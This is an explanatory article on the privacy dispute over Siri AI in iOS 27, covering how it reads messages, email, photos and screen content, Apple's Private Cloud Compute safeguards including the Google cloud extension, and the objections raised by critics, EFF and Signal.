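# The privacy dispute over Siri AI's access to messages, email and photos in iOS 27

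## What Apple released and how the dispute began

Siri AI is the rebuilt assistant in iOS 27, the iPhone operating system that Apple released on September 14, 2026. It can search a user's messages, email, photos and other app content to answer questions and can carry out tasks inside apps. The older assistant, Siri Classic, had access to far less of this material. Objections began the day after Apple announced Siri AI in June. They came from a cryptography blog, consumer technology writers, a conservative news site and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group.

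### What the new assistant does

On June 8, Apple (2026) presented Siri AI as an assistant that users can talk with at length and ask follow-up questions. MacRumors' guide *Siri AI in iOS 27* groups the main changes into personal context, knowledge of the wider world, on-screen awareness and actions in apps.

Personal context is Apple's name for what Siri AI can draw on from the user's own messages, email, photos, calendar and other apps. Apple gives mild examples, such as a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, the hotel confirmation number in an old email, or photos from a recent trip. The sample questions in the MacRumors guide better show how far the search goes. A user can ask for the door code that Sarah texted, the lease that a landlord emailed last month, or the name of the person they had lunch with two Tuesdays ago. If no single message answers the lunch question, Siri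 AI might have to work out the name from a calendar entry, a text or a photo. It searches the Spotlight index, the phone's catalogue of app content, which includes other companies' apps if their developers connect them to it.

On-screen awareness lets Siri AI use whatever is on the display when the user calls it up. In Apple's example, a user with a text about a potluck dinner on screen asks what to bring, discusses it with Siri AI and adds a recipe to the Notes app. According to MacRumors, users can ask about any open app, and about images as well as text. On-screen content includes private chats, which is why the encrypted messaging app Signal acted against this ability in November.

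Siri AI can also act on what it finds, for example by moving a meeting, replying to an email or sending the day's photos to a friend. It can use other companies' apps if their developers have described the apps' functions to Siri through Apple's App Intents framework. In Mail and Messages, it can imitate the way the user normally writes to a particular person, so someone who sends their manager short bullet points will get a draft in the same style. A new Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between the user's devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

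The remaining ability, answering general questions from the web, is the one Siri AI shares with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has drawn the least objection. According to MacRumors, unlike those chatbots, Siri AI can access the personal data in a user's apps.

Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training the algorithms behind Siri AI. MacRumors says more loosely that Apple used the technologies behind Gemini to develop the next generation of its own Apple Foundation Models. Neither account says that Siri AI sends users' questions to Google's Gemini chatbot. Apple's models answer the questions, running either on the phone or in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a server system designed so that Apple cannot read or keep the data. Apple is also extending PCC to machines in Google's cloud.

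### On the phone, in the cloud, and encrypted in between

Much of the argument is about where Siri AI reads users' content and who else could read it. In on-device processing, the AI model runs on the phone, so the content is not sent to a server. In cloud processing, the phone sends the request, with any content the model needs, to computers in a data centre, which run the model and return the answer. End-to-end encryption means that only the people in a conversation can read the messages, not the company that carries them.

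Ahmed (2026) explained in the SlashGear article *How Much Of Your Personal Data* that Siri AI handles as many requests as it can on the phone and uses PCC for those too complex for the phone's own model. According to Apple's announcement, the Spotlight index is entirely on the device. That leaves open how much of the data found through the index is sent to a server with a complex request.

End-to-end encryption protects a message only while it travels between devices. Signal and WhatsApp use it, and RCS, a texting standard that works between iPhones and Android phones, adopted it more recently. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, one of EFF's two September posts, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) observe that nothing can guarantee what happens to a message once it arrives on a phone. The phone has to show its owner readable text, and an assistant with access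 to that text can read it without breaking any encryption.

### Who can use it

Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any model from the iPhone 16 onward, a range Engadget counted in September as three and a half generations of phones. Apple also lists support for many iPads, Macs with M-series chips, recent Apple Watches and the Vision Pro headset. Among iPhones, Apple in June limited its most powerful on-device model to the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max, and said the model would provide more expressive voices and more accurate dictation.

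Apple launched Siri AI as a public beta with a waitlist, so a compatible phone running iOS 27 was not enough to get access in September. Users joined the waitlist by tapping "Try Siri AI (Beta)" on the Siri page of the Settings app. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026) added that Apple would cap daily use and planned to charge for some access later. The waitlist has some bearing on the privacy question because, in the first weeks, installing iOS 27 did not give Siri AI free access to a person's messages unless they had also asked for the beta.

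The beta began in English only. Telecompaper's *Apple launches Siri AI into beta* (2026) listed French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish as due in October, and Apple announced additional languages on October 26.

Apple did not offer Siri AI on iPhones or iPads in the European Union, a decision it attributed to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large digital platforms. It did offer Siri AI on Macs there. In June Apple had also promised it to European owners of the Apple Watch, but its Irish product page lists the watch as excluded, presumably because Siri AI on a watch needs a nearby iPhone that can run it. In China, Apple did not offer Siri AI on any device while it worked through regulatory requirements.

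### From the announcement to Signal's block

Apple first promised many of these features at its developers' conference in June 2024, then failed to deliver them. The delay led to a class action in the United States, which Apple agreed in May 2026 to settle for $250 million, MacRumors reported. Apple presented Siri AI two years late, at its conference on June 8, 2026, and developers could test it that day. The same day, Apple announced in a separate notice that EU law would delay Siri AI on European iPhones and iPads.

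Criticism followed on June 9 in a cryptography blog post, *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), which described what Apple calls "context" as "the raw data of your life". The post started by arguing that an assistant becomes more useful as it knows more about its user, but that this knowledge is deeply private and somebody has to protect it while a model works on it. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, written before the release, also described both the assistant's usefulness and the privacy risk.

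On June 13, *Siri AI may be privacy-first* (Pritchard, 2026), an opinion piece for the consumer site Tom's Guide, raised a different kind of objection. Pritchard accepted that the system was private and perhaps useful, but wrote that its features "creep me out". Better server security would not resolve this complaint, because it does not rest on a fear that the data will leak.

At its autumn iPhone event on September 9, Apple set the release for the following Monday, September 14, and its list of announcements gives that date for both the software updates and the arrival of Siri AI. A new question about data also arose on release day. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) reported that iOS 27 asks users whether Apple may train its models on their data. This training is separate from personal context, which lets Siri AI answer a user's question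 from that user's own data, for example by finding a flight number in an email. Training uses people's data to improve a model that others will also use, and Apple does it only if the user opts in.

The conservative press took up the subject on September 15, when WorldNetDaily ran an article from the Daily Caller News Foundation. In *Apple turns Siri A.I. into a search engine*, Kresak (2026) used the rest of the headline to criticize the search engine as one "for your most private data". The site's summary line is similar to Apple's wording in June about finding what users need across their messages. Apple and Kresak describe the feature in similar terms but disagree about whether such a search engine is welcome.

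EFF published its two posts on September 18. In one, Portnoy and Klosowski discussed encrypted messaging in general. They treated AI features that run entirely on the phone as less worrying and asked whether trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-protected areas meant to keep even a server's operator from reading the data inside, solve the problem for the rest. The other, *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), is a practical guide. In it, Klosowski conceded that the new Siri is far more powerful and arguably more useful, but "at the cost of deeper access". He also pointed to a change that users could easily miss. Turning on Siri AI merges Siri with Spotlight, the phone's built-in search, so a person who pulls down on the screen to look for an app or a contact also calls up Siri.

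Some technology writers thought the alarm was overdone. In a September 26 article, Ahmed agreed that Siri could now access much more of a user's information but saw no reason to panic, arguing that Apple itself still cannot read anyone's email or texts. Adorno (2026), in *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever*, showed readers of the technology site BGR on October 18 how to stop Siri from learning from individual apps.

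By October 28, Apple had released iOS 27.2, which added a setting called Excluded Apps that bars Siri, Search and suggestions from the apps a user picks. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, counted it as a win for Encrypt It Already, a campaign EFF had begun earlier that year, which had asked for such a control. A day later, Kasiya (2026) reported the change for BGR in *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access*.

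The messaging company Signal was not satisfied with the new setting, and in November it updated its iPhone and Android apps to keep AI assistants out of private chats. In *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, published on the German site netzpolitik.org on November 23, Reuter (2026) noted that Signal had warned about such assistants before and that the problem extends beyond one app's defences. Cluley (2026) reported in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* that the block applies to Google's assistant as well as Apple's. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomed it as a useful new barrier and stressed that Signal had turned it on by default. Excluded Apps requires each user to find the setting and choose the apps.

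### Three positions

Apple says Siri AI runs on the phone or in Private Cloud Compute, where Apple does not store personal data and cannot see it. The company also says outside experts can verify this at any time.

Critics such as Pritchard do not want an assistant to have access to so much of a person's life, even if all the data stays private.

Digital rights groups, most persistently EFF, focus on encrypted messaging and user control. They argue that AI built into a device should never access encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in.

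## How Siri AI finds and reads personal data

Siri AI gets messages, email and photos mainly from the Spotlight index. It also reads what is on the screen when the user activates the assistant, and it can query apps through Apple's App Intents framework. Each route has its own limits. At launch, for example, a developer could keep an app's content out of the index, but Siri AI could still read text on that app's screen.

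### The orchestrator

A few hours after the June announcement, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, explained the design to reporters. According to the transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, software that Apple calls the system orchestrator takes each request and coordinates everything else. It searches the Spotlight index for personal content. For actions, such as sending a message, it uses the App Toolbox, which gives it access to the functions of installed apps. It can also use what is on the screen at the time of the request.

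Small AI models on the phone handle preliminary tasks, such as turning speech into text and interpreting the words and pictures on the screen. The orchestrator then sends the request to a model that can answer it, either on the phone or, for harder questions, in Private Cloud Compute. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told the same audience that the goal is to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay. He did not mention sensitivity as a criterion, so by his description a hard question about a medical letter would go to a server as readily as one about a recipe.

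The keynote demonstration, as Scientific American described it, combined most of these parts. A presenter asked for the World Cup schedule and then for help planning a party around one match. Siri AI took the schedule from the web, suggested dishes from the two countries playing, and searched the user's Messages history for a mention of coconut cookies. It then drafted an invitation with the menu and prepared to send it to a group chat, and the presenter never opened an app. Siri AI would have found the mention of cookies through the Spotlight index and sent the invitation through an action that Messages offers.

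Apple says in its privacy notice of September 14 that the system uses information from across the user's apps and is designed to select the data a generative model needs for the task. The model that writes the answer therefore receives only that selection, not the whole mailbox. A complicated request might still require several searches and a larger selection.

### What the Spotlight index holds

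The index is older than Siri AI. The tool that developers use to add structured app content to it dates from iOS 18, and typed searches on the phone use the same index, even for people who have never tried Siri AI. Apple began preparing the index for the new assistant before the release of iOS 27. Version 26.6 optimized it for iOS 27, according to Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates*.

Siri AI can search the index by meaning as well as by exact words. In *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a session for developers at Apple's June conference, engineer Dan Niemeyer gave the example of asking for messages with a friend about movies. A search by meaning can find a message that only names a film, which a search for the word "movies" would miss. Systems of this kind usually turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.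 They then look for the stored texts whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. Users can also search photos by what they show. The sample requests listed by MacRumors include one for pictures from 2024 with pancakes in them.

By default, Siri AI can search a user's emails, text messages, files, photos, notes and calendar entries. A user who wants it to search less has to block individual apps. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* reported that indexing everything on a phone can take several days after the upgrade, and that Apple suggests leaving the phone plugged in for longer to speed this up.

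In the Apple developer forum thread *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas*, a developer asked whether the phone sends indexed content to Apple or to Private Cloud Compute to prepare it for searching. Apple said in June that the index and the App Toolbox work entirely on the device. If that is accurate, the phone does not send content to either one for this purpose.

### How other companies' apps get in or stay out

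Niemeyer explained to developers from other companies how to add their apps' content to the index. Developers first describe each type of content as an "entity". In a mail app, each message would be an entity, and in a photo app, each picture and each album would be. They then match their entities to Apple's schemas, which are ready-made definitions of common things such as messages, contacts and documents. This lets Siri AI treat a message in one app like a message in another. Finally, they mark which parts Spotlight should make searchable, such as the body of a message, and add the entities to the index.

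In a more advanced session, Apple engineer Antonio Cancio also told developers to update an entry when its content changes and to delete it when the user removes the content. If a developer doesn't do this, a note the user deleted in the app could presumably remain searchable for a while.

The simplest way for a developer to withhold content is not to index it. If an app indexes some of its content, the developer can keep an entity out with hideInSpotlight, a property listed in Apple's *IndexedEntity* documentation. The developer can also index a message's sender and date but leave the text unsearchable. The developer who asked where the index is located also asked how to exclude sensitive items or single fields, which these two controls partly allow.

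Engadget's tester mainly used Gmail's app for email, but Siri AI found delivery messages only when the tester used Apple's built-in Mail app. The most likely explanation is that the Gmail app had not yet connected its content to Siri AI. If so, how easily Siri AI can find an email depends on which app holds it, and someone who reads work email in a separate app might expose it to Siri AI just by also adding the account to Mail.

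### What App Intents adds

The App Intents framework accounts for only part of Siri AI's access. Niemeyer called it the foundation for bringing an app to Siri, and it includes the tool for adding content to the index. But an app intent itself only describes an action, such as sending a message or playing a song. According to Apple's *App Intents* documentation, the compiler, the program that turns a developer's code into a finished app, generates the information that Siri uses to discover these actions. This happens before anybody installs the app, so the descriptions cannot contain anyone's messages.

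Federighi made the same division when he said that the index gives access to personal content and the App Toolbox gives access to actions. The content of messages, email and photos therefore comes from the index. Divya Ravi, an iOS engineer, divided the two less strictly when answering a question in the forum thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, saying that personal context comes from both indexed content and intents that follow Apple's schemas.

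Ravi's version allows for apps that supply content on request. Some apps' data is too large to index, changes too often or is kept on a server. Their developers can have Siri AI pass the relevant part of the user's question to the app, which searches its own data and returns the matches. Cancio's example was a music app that indexes its playlists but not its songs. This method also gives the app part of what the user said to Siri.

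Siri AI may be able to search many apps in which it can do little else, because actions have tighter limits than searches. Apple groups its schemas for actions into domains such as mail, photos and messages, and a developer whose app does something else may find no schema that fits. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a forum thread started by the developer zulfishah, a participant called quasistoic reported that Apple's engineers had stressed this limit in a question-and-answer session, saying that Siri AI can discover an app's content without a matching schema but can take only those actions that fit one. An Apple engineer in the other thread said that, as an exception, an app can offer Siri up to ten shortcuts of its own, and Ravi added that these still depend on set phrases.

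How well Siri AI can answer questions about unusual content is less clear. In *IndexedEntities and Siri AI*, a developer with a campus app covering Ohio State University complained that typed Spotlight searches found the app's buildings and accessible entrances, but Siri AI searched the web instead. A member of Apple's developer relations team replied that indexing makes items searchable, but Siri cannot answer a conversational question about them unless the developer builds an intent for that question. This nearly contradicts Niemeyer, who had told developers that Siri can reason over indexed content and use it to answer questions.

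Cancio's session suggests a way to reconcile the two. He said that an app's domain determines whether its indexed content becomes searchable by meaning. Apple has domains for mail, messages and photos, but none that obviously fits a campus building. If that is the explanation, the uncertainty mostly affects niche apps rather than the content at issue in the privacy dispute.

Developers can also use App Intents to give Siri AI a record of what people do in their apps. When someone sends a message by tapping through an app, the developer can "donate" that action to the system, which keeps it in a temporary transcript. Siri AI might then infer which app the person prefers for a particular contact. Cancio said that Apple Intelligence cannot learn from taps inside an app unless the developer donates them, but that the system already has information about anything the user does through Siri or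 the Shortcuts app.

Siri AI may ask the user to confirm an action before carrying it out. Cancio said that unintended side effects are a known risk with large language models, the kind of AI behind Siri AI, and that confirmation matters most when an action affects other people. For example, Siri AI may change a private calendar event without asking but ask first if the event has other attendees. It treats content as private unless the developer marks it as shared, so users could get too few checks if a developer fails to mark shared content.

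### What Siri AI reads from the screen

On-screen awareness works without the index. Cancio explained that Siri AI can read the text on the display when a user starts a request, but that without help from the developer it gets only what is visible. In a music app, for example, it might be unable to name the artist if the name is not on the screen.

A developer can extend on-screen awareness by linking displayed items to the app's entities. Siri AI can then answer more detailed questions about a song, or play "the third one" in a list. For long lists, the links can also cover items the user has selected and then scrolled out of sight.

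It also lets users move content from one app to another. Niemeyer's example was a request to email a reply from a chat to the speaker's wife. Siri AI has to work out which message the user means and then pass it to the email app. He told developers that the chat app needs no information about what happens next. If the chat was end-to-end encrypted, the emailed copy loses that protection unless the email system provides its own. In this example, only the user asked for the transfer, not the other person in the chat.

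For private messaging, the basic ability matters more than these extras. Even if a chat app keeps every conversation out of the index and offers Siri no actions, Siri AI can read whichever chat is open when the user activates Siri, unless the app also blocks this kind of access, as Signal did in November.

### The sources, at launch and after iOS 27.2

Apple added more sources six weeks after the release. The anoni.net community's *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), an article on a privacy news site, lists the additions from Apple's October 26 release notes. The table combines these additions with the sources that MacRumors and Apple described for iOS 27.

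| What Siri AI can read | Available since |
|---|---|
| Email and text messages | iOS 27 |
| Photos, files and notes | iOS 27 |
| Calendar events | iOS 27 |
| Content that other companies' apps make available | iOS 27 |
| What is on the screen when the user calls it up | iOS 27 |
| Photos attached in Messages | iOS 27.2 |
| Attendees of calendar events | iOS 27.2 |
| Voicemails | iOS 27.2 |
| Safari browsing history and Reading List (pages saved for later) | iOS 27.2 |
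| Past conversations with Siri AI | iOS 27.2 |

Some of the additions fill obvious gaps. Siri AI is more likely to be able to tell a user whom they had lunch with two weeks ago if it can access the calendar event's list of attendees. Browsing history differs from messages and photos because it shows what a person looked up without telling anyone, perhaps about an illness or a new job. Voicemails, like messages, contain the words of people who never agreed to let an assistant read them.

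Siri AI's past conversations with the user are the only source of personal data that it produces itself. MacRumors' *iOS 27.2 Features* (2026) gives the example of a user asking about a restaurant that Siri AI recommended earlier.

iOS 27.2, the update that expanded this list, also introduced the Excluded Apps setting. As anoni.net points out, Siri AI can reach more sources after the update for people who already used it. Someone who installed the update for the new privacy control but never opened the setting gave Siri AI more access.

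### Finding a hotel confirmation number

In June, Apple gave the example of Siri AI finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It did not explain the steps at the time, but they can be inferred from its descriptions of Siri AI's parts.

Suppose a user asks aloud for the confirmation number of their hotel in Lisbon. The booking email came four months ago under the subject line "Your stay is booked". A model on the phone turns the speech into text. The orchestrator, which also runs on the phone, treats this as a question about personal content and searches the phone's Spotlight index. The number could also be in a text from a travelling companion or in a saved file, so the search probably covers more than Mail.

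Because the index supports searches by meaning, the email can turn up even though its subject line contains neither "confirmation" nor "Lisbon". The search may also return other items, such as an earlier booking the user cancelled or an advertisement from the same hotel.

The orchestrator then gives a model the question and the material it has selected. Apple says the system identifies the data that the model needs, but its privacy notice does not specify whether that means one line, a whole email or several emails. If the model receives a whole booking email, it often receives more than the booking number, which may include a home address, part of a card number, the dates when the house will be empty and the names of other guests.

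The phone's own model seems well able to handle a lookup this simple. If it does, neither the question nor the email leaves the device. If the orchestrator uses Private Cloud Compute instead, the phone sends the question and presumably the selected text, since the model there needs the email to find the number. The index and the rest of the mailbox stay on the phone. According to anoni.net, the user cannot tell from the screen where the request was processed.

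A harder request would be more likely to go to a server. For example, the user might ask Siri AI to compare the hotel booking with their flights, work out when to leave for the airport and write to a friend about dinner. That takes several searches and at least one action, and Subramanya said Apple's largest server model handles complex reasoning and tool use. The selected material would also include flight details and perhaps messages from the friend.

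When Siri AI gives the confirmation number, the Siri app saves the answer in the user's conversations. Since iOS 27.2, Siri AI has also been able to use that conversation later. Deleting the original email would probably not remove the number from the saved conversation.

The user might then ask how late the hotel's restaurant is open. Siri AI has to look this up on the web, where different rules apply. Apple says in *Search & Privacy*, a notice dated October 26, that when Siri needs the web, it may send all or part of the request to Apple, which may store it. Apple says it does not link this information to the user's Apple Account. But the lookup would presumably have to include the hotel's name, which Siri AI learned from the email, to find the right restaurant.

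## Apple's case: the data stays on the phone or in sealed servers

Apple tells its critics that Siri AI can use a person's messages without Apple being able to read them. This claim depends on how much of the work the phone does itself and how well Private Cloud Compute (PCC) protects the requests the phone sends to it.

### What stays on the phone

Apple argues that searching ten years of email for a hotel booking does not show the company the mailbox or the results, because the Spotlight index is on the phone. *Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2024 post in which Apple introduced its server system, also argues that data held only on people's own devices gives attackers no central store to break into. An attacker would have to break into each phone separately to get its index.

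The phone can also write many answers itself. Apple described two on-device models in June. The smaller one has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves. The larger one, for newer devices, has 20 billion, too many to fit in the phone's working memory, so it uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time and keeps the rest in storage. In Apple's own tests, graders preferred the smaller model's text answers on 45.6 percent of prompts and its 2025 predecessor's on 23.3 percent. Better on-device models should let more requests stay on the phone, though Apple gave no figure for how many do.

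For some lookups in Apple's databases, the phone uses private information retrieval, which lets the server return the matching item without being able to read the request or the result. Apple's example is fetching a ready-made custom emoji that fits a phrase the user often types.

Siri AI does not always try the phone first, however. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a notice dated October 26, says that PCC may analyze a request to work out the best way to respond, and may conclude that the phone can answer it. In June, Ars Technica's *Apple says its AI is still private* reported that software on the device decides which model to use. Both can be true if the phone decides whether to consult PCC and PCC then plans the response. Either way, the words "find my hotel confirmation number" may leave the phone even when the email with the number does not. Apple's case therefore depends on PCC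 for some simple requests as well as for hard ones. Apple does not send Siri requests to PCC for people who have not turned on Siri AI.

### Five requirements for a private server

End-to-end encryption cannot hide a request from the server that answers it, because the model has to read the request. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stays encrypted, but the security firm Trail of Bits explained in *PCC* (2024) that it does not yet work at the scale of large language models. Apple therefore had to build a server that could read personal data without letting anyone else read it.

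Cloud companies usually promise not to keep or look at such data. Apple's engineers listed ways that promise can fail even if the company means it. A software update might accidentally start logging users' questions. An administrator trying to rescue a failing server might copy its data, or criminals might steal the administrator's password. Outsiders generally couldn't detect any of this. Apple set five requirements meant to make these failures technically impossible, or at least hard to hide.

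| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Using a person's data for anything except their request, or keeping it after the answer goes back, even for debugging |
| Enforceable guarantees | Relying on a promise, or on equipment that outsiders cannot analyze, to protect the data |
| No privileged runtime access | Special access that lets staff get around the protections, even in an emergency |
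| Non-targetability | Attacking one chosen person's data without attacking the whole system |
| Verifiable transparency | Running different software from what researchers have inspected |

To meet the requirement on staff access, Apple left out tools that most data centres depend on. Its PCC servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, the program administrators normally use to control a machine from elsewhere. Only measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the server.

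Non-targetability deals with an attacker who can physically get at a server. Apple takes high-resolution images of each machine's components before sealing it and checks it again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Its engineers acknowledged that a very skilled attacker might still extract data from a server in use. They designed the system so that such an attacker would get a small share of requests from unknown people, and could not choose whose.

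Apple promised to record every PCC software release in a public log that it can add to but cannot secretly alter. It also promised to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if a relevant update came out. A release could therefore handle people's requests for some weeks before researchers could examine it, although Apple could not later hide that the release had been used. In October 2024, Apple also released a security guide, some of the source code and a way to run the PCC software on a Mac. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple offered rewards to anyone who could show how to break the system's privacy guarantees.

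### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Whoever runs an ordinary server can usually inspect the memory of any program on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to prevent this. Google Cloud engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that a TEE extends encryption from data in storage or in transit to data in use. The chip isolates the protected area from the rest of the computer, including the operating system that the server's owner controls.

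A TEE does not help if the software inside it leaks the data, so a phone also needs attestation, a signed statement from the server's hardware identifying the software it is running. The hardware computes a measurement of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a key that the server's operator cannot extract. NVIDIA, which makes the AI chips in Google's part of PCC, describes attestation as a check made before any sensitive data is released, so the phone has not sent any if the check fails.

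Attestation can show which program a server is running, but not whether that program is free of serious flaws. Apple combines attestation with the public log so that researchers can look for flaws in the same software that the phone will accept.

In its own data centres, Apple applies these ideas to the whole server. The Secure Enclave, a security processor that iPhones also have, controls which code can run on the machine and protects the keys that decrypt requests.

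### One request through Private Cloud Compute

In the harder version of the Lisbon request, the user wants the hotel booking compared with their flights and a message to a friend about dinner. The phone combines the prompt, the choice of model, some settings and, presumably, the text selected from the user's apps.

When the phone needs an available server, a load balancer, a machine that spreads work among servers, offers it a small group. The load balancer has no information identifying the user or the phone, so an attacker who controlled one server could not use the load balancer to send a particular person's requests to that server. A relay run by another company also hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

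PCC still has to verify that the request comes from a legitimate device. The phone attaches a single-use credential made with a blind signature, which works like signing a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signer can later recognize the signature as genuine but cannot tell whose document it was, because they signed it without seeing it.

Next, the phone checks that each server it has been offered has a valid hardware certificate and that the server's attested software matches a release in the public log. If either check fails, the phone does not send that server the request. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass both checks can open it. The relay and the load balancer pass the request along without the keys to read it.

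One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the result to the phone and then deletes the data. In case a software error leaves data behind, the server also periodically recycles the memory it uses for personal data. Its storage becomes unreadable after every restart, because the Secure Enclave creates new random encryption keys and does not save the old ones.

Apple may keep some information about the request, such as its approximate size, how long it took and which features it used. Apple says this information does not include the request's content and that it cannot link the information to the user. Users can turn on the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report in the phone's privacy settings and export a list of the requests their phone sent to PCC.

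These protections do not cover everything Siri sends to Apple. In its October notice, Apple says the phone may also send contacts' names and nicknames, the names of people labelled in Photos and a list of installed apps, to help Siri understand what the user says. Apple links this data to a random identifier rather than to the user's account.

### The extension to Google's cloud

The Lisbon request might well go to a server in a Google data centre. Apple runs three models in PCC. AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which is meant for complex reasoning and tasks that require several tools, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud. The general-purpose server model and the image model still run on Apple's own hardware. The requests most likely to combine material from several apps are therefore also the most likely to go to Google's machines.

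Ars Technica attributed the move to a shortage of computing capacity. To run Siri AI entirely on its own servers, Apple would have had to build data centres on a scale it had so far avoided. Apple reported that its graders estimated users' overall satisfaction with text answers to be roughly 10 percent higher for AFM 3 Cloud Pro than for its general server model.

At the June press session, Federighi showed a blank slide to represent how much of Google's system Apple uses. The slide referred to Google's chatbot service, though Google does supply the machines. Welch (2026) reports in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* that Federighi said Apple uses none of the models Google offers its customers. He also said that requests to Siri are never stored or accessible to anyone, which would include Google.

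InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware protection from different companies: NVIDIA's technology protects data on the AI chips, Intel's protects it on the main processors, and Google's Titan chip helps establish that the machine is genuine and started up correctly. Apple controls the PCC software. Sebastien Marineau-Mes, an executive on its AI team, told reporters that Apple devices may communicate only with software that Apple has signed. Google could presumably shut a server down or install other software on it, but iPhones would then not send it requests.

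Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published the day it announced Siri AI, that it does not rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs) alone. One reason is side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secret data from signs such as how long a calculation takes, without reading the protected memory. Customers normally rely on a TEE to keep out the other software on the machine. Apple treats that software as something it must also secure and let researchers inspect, and it worked with Google on an open-source version.

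Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in PCC, which should make it harder to add an altered one unnoticed. For any component that could leak personal data if tampered with, at least two security systems from independent vendors must support the attestation, so a flaw in one vendor's chip should not be enough to make a compromised server look safe. The attestation keys are held in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input.

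If all this works, Google's staff can see that a PCC server is busy but cannot read the data it is processing. NVIDIA says more broadly that not even the system's builders can look at people's data. Google and NVIDIA sell this technology, so their support is not independent evidence.

The extension was unfinished when Apple announced it. Apple said in June that the Google servers would gradually gain the full set of protections during the summer preview, which would put completion around the September release. It promised to publish the software for these servers too, and to give researchers access to live ones in a special research mode. It planned to launch the research programme and update the security guide later in the year. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reported Apple's claim that outsiders could verify the Google part of PCC as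 well. But Scientific American wrote in June that people largely had to take Apple's word for the arrangement's security until the company opened it to inspection.

### Support from outside Apple

Specialists praised the original PCC before Siri AI existed. Trail of Bits called the design exceptional and said the effort behind it exceeded that of most other cloud AI services. The software developer Simon Willison was most impressed by the guarantees that Apple could enforce technically and outsiders could verify. Willison (2024) pointed out that a private system also has to stay private when its owner changes the code. Both responded within days to Apple's description of a system on its own hardware, and neither assessed the later extension to Google.

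Florian Schaub, who studies usable privacy at the University of Michigan, gave a more qualified endorsement after the announcement of Siri AI. He told Scientific American that ordinary users often do not know enough to judge code for themselves. But Apple publishes its specifications and opens its systems to researchers and regulators, which in his view "at least facilitates external validation of their claims". If experts have the access and time to examine PCC's software, iPhone owners can benefit without reading it themselves, because a researcher who finds a hidden copy of users' requests can tell everyone else.

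Ahmed went further in September, concluding that Apple cannot read anyone's email or texts. He relied on Apple's description of the design and reported no test of his own. His reading of the design is sound for content that Siri AI finds on the phone, since no step gives an Apple employee a readable copy. He also noted that Siri AI often tells users where it is looking, such as in their messages or email. This helps them notice which content it is using, but doesn't show whether a server is involved.

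### Saved conversations

PCC deletes the Lisbon request after answering it, but the Siri app keeps the conversation and by default syncs it through iCloud. According to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, some short commands, such as setting a timer, do not appear in the app's history. Users can choose to keep conversations for 30 days, one year or forever in Settings > Siri > Keep Conversations.

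In the beta, the new Siri app kept conversations forever by default. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* warned about this default because the older Siri just answered questions, while the new app builds up a "permanent digital diary" of health questions, draft messages and passing thoughts. The article also expressed unease about having all this in the cloud.

Apple addresses concerns about the cloud by syncing the conversation history with end-to-end encryption, so the company cannot read it. Someone who can unlock one of the user's devices still can, such as a partner who knows the passcode or a child using the family iPad. They could find an old conversation about a medical appointment without searching the user's email.

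A shorter setting reduces this risk, but the shortest automatic setting is 30 days, while PCC deletes a request as soon as it has answered it. Anyone who wants a conversation gone sooner has to delete it manually by pressing and holding it.

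## The critics' case against so much access

Apple's defence concerns who can read personal data while Siri AI is using it. Some critics object to an assistant searching so much personal data at all. Popular coverage often combines that objection with suspicions that Apple's employees or Google will see the data, but the evidence for each is different.

### A search engine for private data

The conservative press made the complaint most bluntly. The headline on Kresak's article called Siri AI a search engine for private data, and WorldNetDaily tagged the article "Big Brother". In June, Apple had described the same ability as "surfacing relevant information from a user's personal messages, emails, photos, and more" (quoted in Audacy's *Apple's Siri is about to get more personal via AI*).

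The headline accurately describes what Siri AI does. On its product page, Apple invites customers to search for a photo from years ago or find "an email buried in your inbox". Lovejoy (2026) reported in July, in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*, that the latest test version for developers could also pull information from other companies' apps.

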